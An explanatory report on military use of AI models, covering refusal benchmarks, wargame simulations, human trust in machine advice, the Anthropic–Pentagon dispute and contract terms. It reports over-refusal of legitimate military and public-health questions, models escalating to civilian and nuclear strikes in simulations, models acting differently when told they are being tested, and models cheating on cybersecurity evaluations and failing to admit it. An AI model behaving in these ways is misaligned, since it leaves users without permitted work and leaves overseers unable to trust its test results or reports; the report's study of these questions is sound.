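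The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and they conclude that armed forces need specialised models that never refuse. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that other developers' models refuse often. But it also reported that its own EdgeRunner 20B, which it had trained for military work on top of an open OpenAI model, answered only 3 per cent of the questions, the same share as the original. Another of its models, built on one from the French company Mistral, answered 63.7 per cent, slightly fewer than DeepSeek R1. Military training evidently does not remove refusals unless the developer sets out to remove them. FitzGerald and colleagues also altered an open model so that it refused far less often, though its average performance on other military tasks fell slightly.

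### Questions about the rules of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement (which tell troops when they may use force) and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. AI models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them. In one question, a unit finds a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians, and the model must pick the rule that limits the attack. The correct answer combines proportionality with feasible precautions.

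The models refused 33 times in almost 11,000 attempts, or about 0.3 per cent. Fifteen of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, never refused. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions, DeepSeek R1 seven, and Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B six each.

Johns and colleagues single out DeepSeek R1 as unstable and write that it refused questions in nine of their twelve categories. That count cannot be right if the model refused only seven questions, because each question belongs to one category. The figure of nine may be for Qwen. Still, DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest refusal rate of the 21 models, although it had answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model.

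The two studies' results conflict less than their rankings do. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 per cent of the exam questions and 25.8 per cent of the veterans' questions, so it refused far more often in the study where it ranked better. It ranked badly on the exam because most other models refused nothing, so seven refusals were enough to put it near the bottom. Some of the seven may also have been answers in the wrong format, because Johns and colleagues counted any reply they could not match to A, B or C as a refusal, and DeepSeek R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. FitzGerald and colleagues' judge would have been less likely to count such replies as refusals.

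The content of the questions matters more. Johns and colleagues went through theirs by hand to avoid violence, because they did not want alarming words to set off safety filters. The veterans had done nearly the opposite. GPT-5 Mini, which both teams tested, shows how much this matters: it refused none of the exam questions and 94.7 per cent of the veterans'. A model may readily explain when a soldier is allowed to fire and then refuse to help him plan the attack. (Whether its explanation is correct is a separate matter.)

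Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when troops may fire their weapons, apparently because of alarming terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen refused questions about neutral countries, which Johns and colleagues attribute to its guardrails on political topics. They argue that even rare refusals are serious because they tend to concern high-stakes matters, such as opening fire or handling detainees. The evidence for this pattern is weak, with only 33 refusals, but the pattern is plausible because the rules for the gravest decisions contain many violent words. Refusing questions about these decisions would also do the most harm if the user had no time to rephrase, as in the emergencies that Pentagon officials describe.

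### Refusals in government use

The best-documented refusals in the litigation came from the commercial model at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in 2025, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble questions about biological weapons. The government's lawyers raised the incident repeatedly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic dealt with them. But the repair took time, and Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved" in an email exchange with the Pentagon that began in December. A public health agency can probably wait for such a repair, but a military headquarters in the middle of an operation might not be able to.

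The evidence on military and intelligence work is thinner. It consists mainly of the D.C. Circuit's general remark about refused government tasks and PJ Media's short list of examples: threat assessments, classified documents and violent intercepts. Anthropic said in its brief to the appeals court that standard versions of Claude may refuse classified documents because of their normal guardrails. This default is sensible for the public, since a secret document pasted into a commercial chatbot has quite possibly leaked, but it makes the model a poor tool for an intelligence agency.

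Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. He was referring to contract terms, not trained refusals, and Anthropic might not have heard about a refusal because it cannot see what military users type. The company said that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the Pentagon did not dispute this. That feedback could still miss refusals, because an analyst whose request fails may reword it or do the work by hand without telling the supplier.

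### What Claude Gov changed

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, four months before the Pentagon started using Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Claude Gov has different safeguards from the civilian models and can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". Its government addendum to the usage policy removed some civilian restrictions.

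An analyst with a secret report on a foreign army needs both a model that will read it and terms that allow intelligence analysis.

Claude Gov's training should have dealt with most refusals caused by classification markings. Refusals caused by violent content are probably harder to remove, because the model has to judge what a request is for, which is much more difficult than recognising a marking at the top of a page. Anthropic may already have fixed many of the refusals that the D.C. Circuit cited if they came from the commercial model, but the Pentagon's worry about the next version is more reasonable if they came from Claude Gov.

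Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less" but gives no figure, and FitzGerald and colleagues did not test them. The Pentagon is better placed to find out. Before it approves a new Claude model, it and the cloud providers already test the model on prompts that imitate real work and compare the results with those of other models and of people. If they added the veterans' 221 questions, they could see how often each new version refuses before anyone depends on it.

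## Are current models reliable enough for military decisions?

A model that answers every military question may still answer badly. Amodei wants to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons because he thinks today's models are too unreliable, but no published experiment has put a leading language model in control of such a weapon. Researchers have had models play commanders and national leaders in simulated wars, and have measured how soldiers respond to a machine's advice. The results are good reasons not to let a general-purpose model choose targets or manage a crisis by itself, but much weaker evidence about a model that sorts intelligence for an officer who checks its work.

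### Choosing targets in an air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model each ran an unnamed country through 14 turns of an air war. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Half were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

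| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Deliberately attacking a civilian site breaks the rule of distinction, so the right number in the middle column is zero. Strikes on dual-use sites may be lawful. Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks. These tolls ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have made the models look safer.

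The evidence of regional bias is weak. Civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions. Gemini 2.5 hit dual-use sites 82 per cent more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, but most of the other regional differences could have been due to chance. Ten simulations per region are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

These models chose civilian strikes less often than chance would predict. Six countries taking three actions a turn make up to 252 choices per simulation, and random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. The options were also unrealistic, because a competent targeting staff would not offer a commander a refugee camp as a target. Drinkall acknowledges that including so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. Still, a model that bombs hospitals even occasionally is unfit to choose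 targets unsupervised. ARMOR 2025's exam questions could not have revealed this behavior, because they test whether a model knows the rule, not whether it follows it.

### Crises and deadlines

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all tended to escalate simulated conflicts. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

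In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

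Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

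The most useful result for testing is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have considered the model cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all of those it played against other models. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. One of the two leaders was written as risk-tolerant, and every game produced a winner, so a model that refused to concede may simply have been trying to win.

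*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American graduate students who had received the same briefings and options in four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of 63 decisions. In the second, they agreed in only 16 to 33 per cent of 45 decisions, about what guessing would produce with three to six options each time. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire exercise, where it was highest, had only one round.

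Disagreeing with students is not necessarily a mistake, and the students also chose harsher actions in the second round. The models' explanations should worry a military user more. All six models gave mainly cooperation and stability as reasons for their choices, even as those choices became more severe. An officer who judged a plan by the model's explanation could easily think the plan was milder than it was.

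### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Decision support relies on an officer to catch bad recommendations. Critics fear automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Each cadet did this ten times. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

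In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably much too high. It is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

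*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, provides clearer evidence of aversion. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detail removed the difference. The added detail is an improvement only if the recommendation is sound, since a convincing explanation can also lead people to approve a bad strike.

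Neither experiment supports the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine suggests, but both gave people an easier job than a wartime headquarters does. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list usually sees the machine's answer first. The cadets also judged ten aircraft rather than hundreds of targets a day for weeks. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026).

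Public evidence on how carefully officers check targets at that pace is poor. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had only 20 seconds to validate a target, but Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong.

A human check can also fail even when the reviewer does not trust the AI too much. War on the Rocks (2026) describes how AI can narrow the options before a commander knows there was a choice to make. Suppose a model summarises forty reports about a building and omits the one that mentions a family moving in. The officer may study the summary carefully and still approve a strike that kills the family. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this error because their cadets saw every aircraft themselves.

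Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, is more concerned that AI could lead to far greater destruction even if every strike were lawful and perfectly checked. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find more targets. He imagines human analysts who find a hundred targets a year and a system that finds fifty a day. He acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and it concerns what an army does with a reliable tool.

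### Models that recognise a test

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. This is sensible only if a model acts in the field as it did in the test.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that adding a single sentence to a prompt can change a model's answers considerably. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to play a leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, giving 12,800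 answers in total.

The added sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. It also changed which factors most affected the answers. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models with the plain prompt, while civilian deaths had the largest effect in 12 with the added sentence. This was mainly because success and public support had less effect; the relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase. A tester who looked only at the scores would have seen the drop in willingness but not the reason for it.

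Chupilkin cannot tell how much of the change came from the word "tested" and how much from "human values", which a model might treat as an instruction to be humane. Testers can leave out both phrases, but a model may still recognize the test. He cites 2024 research by Laine and colleagues, who found that language models can identify whether a prompt resembles a test or real use.

When a model recognises a test, a good result is harder to interpret, because the model may be less careful in real work. Hiding a test of wartime decisions is especially difficult for a military because it has to simulate the war. A model might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise and treat the casualties as fictional.

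Test scores can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, put five leading models through cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported that all five broke the rules to finish tasks, and that AISI warned such cheating would be especially dangerous in areas such as military decision-making. Watching a model in use may not catch what the tests missed, because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

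Testers can still learn a lot by comparing a model's answers to the same problem with and without signs of a test, and with and without a deadline. Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves little time for this.

### The case for purpose-built tools

Supporters of military AI can fairly ask whether humans alone would do better. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The passengers would have survived if the crew had trusted the system more.

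Well-designed tools might prevent other mistakes. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* quotes an argument that AI could help soldiers firing back at enemy artillery to confirm their targets and so comply better with the law. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That figure measures labour, not accuracy, although staff could use any time saved to check more carefully.

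The simulations are poor evidence against such tools because the researchers tested public models, with no military training, in invented crises. A program that only looks for artillery in radar data cannot decide to bomb a hospital, and engineers can measure its errors against thousands of known examples. Maven began as this kind of software, but its earlier record is little evidence of how reliable the language models the military has since added are. Shoker and Dorsey write that these models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

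They also consider the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties to be poor and contested. The Pentagon reported that AI tools had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but this again measures speed. Accuracy can also mislead. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* points out that a strike can count as "precise" if it hits the intended target, however many civilians it kills.

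Shoker and Dorsey propose testing the model together with its data, its operators and the pace at which they work. This is the right test for decision support, and it would give purpose-built tools a fair chance to show their advantages. Directive 3000.09 does not require it because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive covers only weapons. The Pentagon has also lost people who could help, as its centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

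### Which tasks the evidence covers

None of these experiments is a reason to avoid using models for memos, supply records or translation, where mistakes usually do little harm and someone can compare the model's output with the original.

For targeting, the evidence supports requiring tests more than it supports a ban. General-purpose models have chosen unlawful targets in simulations, and trained people have caught many wrong recommendations in experiments. But no public study has measured how such models and trained people work together at wartime speed.

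The evidence indirectly supports Amodei's caution about fully autonomous weapons. A model that sometimes picks civilian targets from a written menu should not have sole control of a strike. But these menu choices do not show whether the model can recognise a truck on camera or help to intercept a missile, and the newest models may do better than those in the simulations. The Pentagon could answer Amodei by showing that the exact version it intends to use performs well with a particular weapon in a particular place.

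The clearest evidence that current models are unreliable comes from their advice on whether to start or escalate a war. They gave very different answers when there was a deadline or one extra sentence. Anthropic's two red lines do not prohibit using models for this advice, as long as a human makes the decision.

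## Does a supplier's refusal change what a military can do?

Even if a developer is right that its model is unfit for a task, its refusal may only send the military to another company. Whether that happens depends mostly on how much the military relies on the product and how soon it can get a similar one. Four refusals since 2018 had very different effects.

### Google, SpaceX and Microsoft

The Pentagon easily replaced Google when the company refused to renew its Project Maven contract. In June 2018, after the staff petition, Google told employees that it would let the contract expire the following March. Other contractors already worked on the project, and the Pentagon had enough time in those nine months to bring in more. Palantir took over much of the work and now runs the Maven Smart System, which does far more than label drone footage.

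SpaceX's refusal over Crimea had an immediate effect. Ukrainian forces depended on Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, and had nothing comparable. In September 2022 they sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol and asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, to switch on coverage near the Crimean coast. He refused, saying that SpaceX would otherwise be complicit in a major act of war. The drones lost contact and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had cut existing coverage during the attack, but Isaacson later corrected this because Starlink had not been working there.

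Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones about six weeks later, on 29 October, though public accounts don't make clear how those drones stayed in contact. The refusal stopped one attack, but the campaign continued. In 2023 the Pentagon bought several hundred Starlink terminals for Ukraine under a deal that, the New York Times reported, let the Pentagon decide where they would work. SpaceX ran the network and could withhold service from any area, which is the kind of power Emil Michael feared Anthropic had. Anthropic has no such control over a copy of Claude on a classified network.

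Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military customer that had apparently already begun to leave. Since 2022 Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. According to a Guardian investigation described in The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the system captured millions of calls a day, and intelligence sources said officers used them to prepare air strikes. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the defence ministry. By then the unit had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands, where Microsoft had stored it, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud.

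JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* reported in May 2026 that other Israeli defence systems had since moved to Amazon and Google. The defence ministry was still expected to seek renewal of its main Microsoft contracts, probably on a smaller scale.

Microsoft also had trouble finding out how its technology was being used. In May 2025 it said that reviews had found no evidence of the technology being used to harm people in Gaza, and it changed course only after journalists described the archive. Its outside investigators then worked only from Microsoft's business records, because Microsoft said customer privacy prevented them from looking at the stored data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs deals with security agencies. Those checks may affect future customers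 more than the cut-off affected Unit 8200.

### Replacing Claude

Claude was harder to replace because military staff had built so much around it. Analysts using Maven fed it data to identify possible targets, and officials used the system to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Swapping the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but Maven also contained prompts and workflows that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

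The Pentagon began testing rivals to Claude at the start of March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. It gave several models, including OpenAI's and Google's, to 25 "power users" in five regional commands, on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told Bloomberg that the models answered the same prompts differently and that users got better results by adjusting their prompts to each model (*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, The Star, 2026). The official gave no scores, and the users' preferences are at best weak evidence of which model makes fewer mistakes. Lauren Kahn, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical errors while its replacement made different ones.

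Other companies quickly offered their models. xAI won approval for classified work in the last week of February, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

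The main direct substitutes for Claude under the eight agreements were the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were included largely for their data centres, and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that some of the companies were still settling the details and that the Pentagon gave no date for when any of the models would be available.

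Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Accounts conflict on when the military stopped using Claude. In August officials said close to 100 per cent of the classified systems that had used Claude had switched, and that Maven no longer used it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). In September Michael put the share at about 90 per cent and said Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased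 the use of Anthropic products". But people familiar with the matter said the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Pentagon officials had a reason to make the change look quick, while the BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, who may not have known which model Maven was running. If the October statement is right, the replacement took a little over seven months, which is longer than the six months Hegseth allowed but much shorter than the contractor's estimate.

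The Pentagon was less strict where it had no good substitute. The National Security Agency, part of the department, kept using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software, on an "experimental" basis. One former official told the New York Times that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to stand by. Michael did not rule out all use of Claude when asked on CNBC in November whether the Pentagon still used it. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

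It is hard to say whether the military ended up with worse tools. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both, but he had pushed for the change. Another official told Vincent that Claude could do at home in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed this more on GenAI.mil's lack of features, such as access to email, than on the models.

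| Supplier | What it withheld | Customer's dependence | Replacement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Image recognition for drone footage | Low | Palantir and other contractors | Nine months' notice, no known gap |
| SpaceX, 2022 | Satellite coverage near Crimea | Very high | Unclear | About six weeks until an attack on Sevastopol |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Some storage and AI services for one unit | High, but the unit could move its data | Amazon, reportedly | Data apparently moved before the cut-off |
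| Anthropic, 2026 | Two uses of Claude | High | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | About seven months to remove Claude |

Anthropic's case differs from the others because the Pentagon lost much more than Anthropic withheld. Anthropic refused two uses, and the Pentagon responded by giving up nearly all the rest.

### Models that need nobody's consent

A military can also use an open-weight model without asking the company that made it. The licence may forbid military use, but such a ban is difficult to enforce. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military uses.

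The Pentagon described open models as a new effort when it announced the May agreements. Nvidia's part centres on its open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Reflection also plans to publish its model weights. The altered model from the military refusals study suggests that removing unwanted refusals reduces performance only slightly.

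Open-weight models trail the best closed ones slightly. The strongest are Chinese, and American experts put China's most advanced models perhaps six months or less behind, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon is unlikely to put a Chinese model on a classified network, so the gap it would face depends on how good American open models are. For other armed forces, a refusal by every leading American company would keep today's best capabilities out of reach for roughly six months.

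Models built by the state are a weaker substitute so far. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* reported that Stanley spoke in March of bringing several models into "government-owned environments". This probably means running companies' models on government computers, so the military would still need the companies for each new version. Unit 8200 has gone further and trained its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, the Guardian reported in 2025. There is no public comparison of that model with commercial ones. A state-built model may be good enough for a narrow job, such as sorting phone calls in one language, without coming close to the best general models.

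### What the refusals achieved

The argument against refusing is that rivals will supply the military instead, and the record mostly supports it. None of the four refusals permanently deprived the military concerned of a capability. Anthropic's refusal did not stop any known use of Claude for the two purposes the company objected to. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The disruption affected programming, data searches and intelligence summaries, all of which Anthropic was willing to support.

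By refusing, Anthropic also lost much of its leverage, which came from being the only supplier on the classified networks. With several models installed, the Pentagon could much more quickly drop the next company that objects. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give way.

On the other reading, refusal is worthwhile even if it prevents nothing directly, because it makes a supplier harder to override. The Pentagon spent seven months, during a war, replacing a tool that many of its staff preferred. Staff lost automated workflows, and Palantir had to rebuild software. A defence secretary who remembers this might prefer to negotiate next time. He might equally decide never to depend on one company again, which is what Hegseth's department says it has done.

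The refusal also made the terms of military AI agreements a public matter. In a letter to Hegseth in July, Warren (2026) requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms it had refused Anthropic. She complained that the department had ignored Congress's earlier requests for details. A quiet agreement in January would probably not have prompted such questions, but the letter did not oblige the Pentagon to answer them.

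Other companies' terms are the best evidence that Anthropic achieved something. Scientific American reported that OpenAI hurriedly added limits on surveillance after the backlash over its Pentagon deal. In July, OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts include all three of its red lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Several of the companies in the May agreements have also said that their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Altman had backed Anthropic's red lines before the deal, so OpenAI might have asked for some limits anyway. But the backlash was so strong largely because Anthropic had just lost its contract over the same issue.

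Refusal seems to have changed the terms and timing of military AI more than what the military could do with it.

### A line that suppliers share

A supplier's refusal limits what a military can do only if no other supplier offers an equally good model for the same use. If four companies sell equally good models and three refuse to let theirs steer armed drones, the military can buy from the fourth, and the refusals change only which company gets the contract. If all four refuse, the military must use a weaker model, build its own or persuade the government to compel a supplier.

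In February that company appeared to be xAI. It had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level and was bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI limited its own part in the contest to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection. If the Pentagon wanted a leading model to do more, it could still ask xAI.

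Altman suggested that most of the AI field shared Anthropic's red lines, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. If he was right, the companies agreed on the principle but did not act on it together. The Pentagon negotiated with each company separately, and one that refused its terms alone could expect to lose its contract to another that accepted them. A formal pact might solve that problem, but competitors that jointly refuse to sell to a customer may break competition law. Any pact among the leading companies would also weaken as open-weight models caught up.

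The main objection to a shared line is that it would give private companies power over public policy. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that, during the February dispute, Michael wrote that the Pentagon would not "bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company". The government can go elsewhere when one company refuses, but when all of them refuse, a few executives have in effect decided what the armed forces may do. The objection is therefore strongest when refusal would be most effective. OpenAI partly accepts the objection, saying that companies should help "inform those decisions, not make them alone".

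A shared line would be easier to defend if it were short, public and open to being overruled. Congress could pass a law requiring suppliers to support a particular use, and its members would have to vote for that use openly. Companies that held to their line until then would delay the decision, but elected representatives would still make it. This defence is much weaker for a long list of restrictions, or one agreed in private, because Congress would have to keep finding and reversing choices made by people nobody had elected.

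## How could a contract give each side what it needs?

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon was an attempt to satisfy both sides. It lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and the company says the agreement also protects its three red lines. OpenAI published extracts on 28 February and 2 March, but not the full text. Several lawyers who read the first extract thought it added almost nothing to existing law. The second extract is stronger, but it covers only surveillance.

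### The clause on weapons

OpenAI's first extract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That condition limits the ban to cases where some other rule already requires human control. Without it, the clause would be close to Anthropic's red line. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the drone that hunts tanks over empty desert could pass the directive's reviews without breaching OpenAI's clause. A second limit, on other "high-stakes decisions", depends on the same condition.

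Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, read both limits as restatements of the general permission. They quote Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who found one real restriction beyond the law, the requirement that the Pentagon follow its own policy. Bullock pointed out that the Pentagon can change that policy whenever it wants.

OpenAI says the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if they are later relaxed, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that "applicable law" was intended to mean the law on the day of signing. OpenAI's claim became more important in June, when President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive.

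The extract contains only one date. Its sentence on testing AI before the military deploys it in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems cites the directive's version of 25 January 2023. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the 2023 testing standard still applies even if Hegseth later changes the directive. But the sentence on human control has no date and refers only to "Department policy". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, wrote in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the date gives OpenAI's claim limited support. Whether that claim holds depends on wording that OpenAI has not published, such as whether the contract adopts the rules "as in effect on" a particular day. Howard and Versweyveld are more sceptical, and think even the testing sentence only describes the directive and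 creates no duty.

They also argue that courts judge a party's conduct by the law in force when it acts, not when it signs the contract. In one case they cite, a railway gave free passes for life to a couple in 1871 and stopped honouring them after Congress banned free passes in 1906. The Supreme Court sided with the railway. In another, savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations, and the Court took this to include ones adopted later.

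These cases show that a contract cannot protect a use that Congress later forbids. OpenAI, by contrast, wants to keep a limit after the government has relaxed the rule behind it. That seems possible, because a customer can promise not to do something the law allows without taking power away from Congress, but the contract would have to say so plainly. Investment treaties and similar agreements sometimes contain a "freezing clause" for this purpose, and OpenAI's extracts do not. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce such a clause against the United States, because the government is not liable when its public and general acts disrupt its own contracts. It is less clear that a defence secretary's revision of an internal directive would count as such an act. The simplest solution would be to attach the 2023 directive to the contract and state that its requirements apply even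 if the Pentagon replaces it.

### The clause on surveillance

The February extract banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. After the backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data it has bought.

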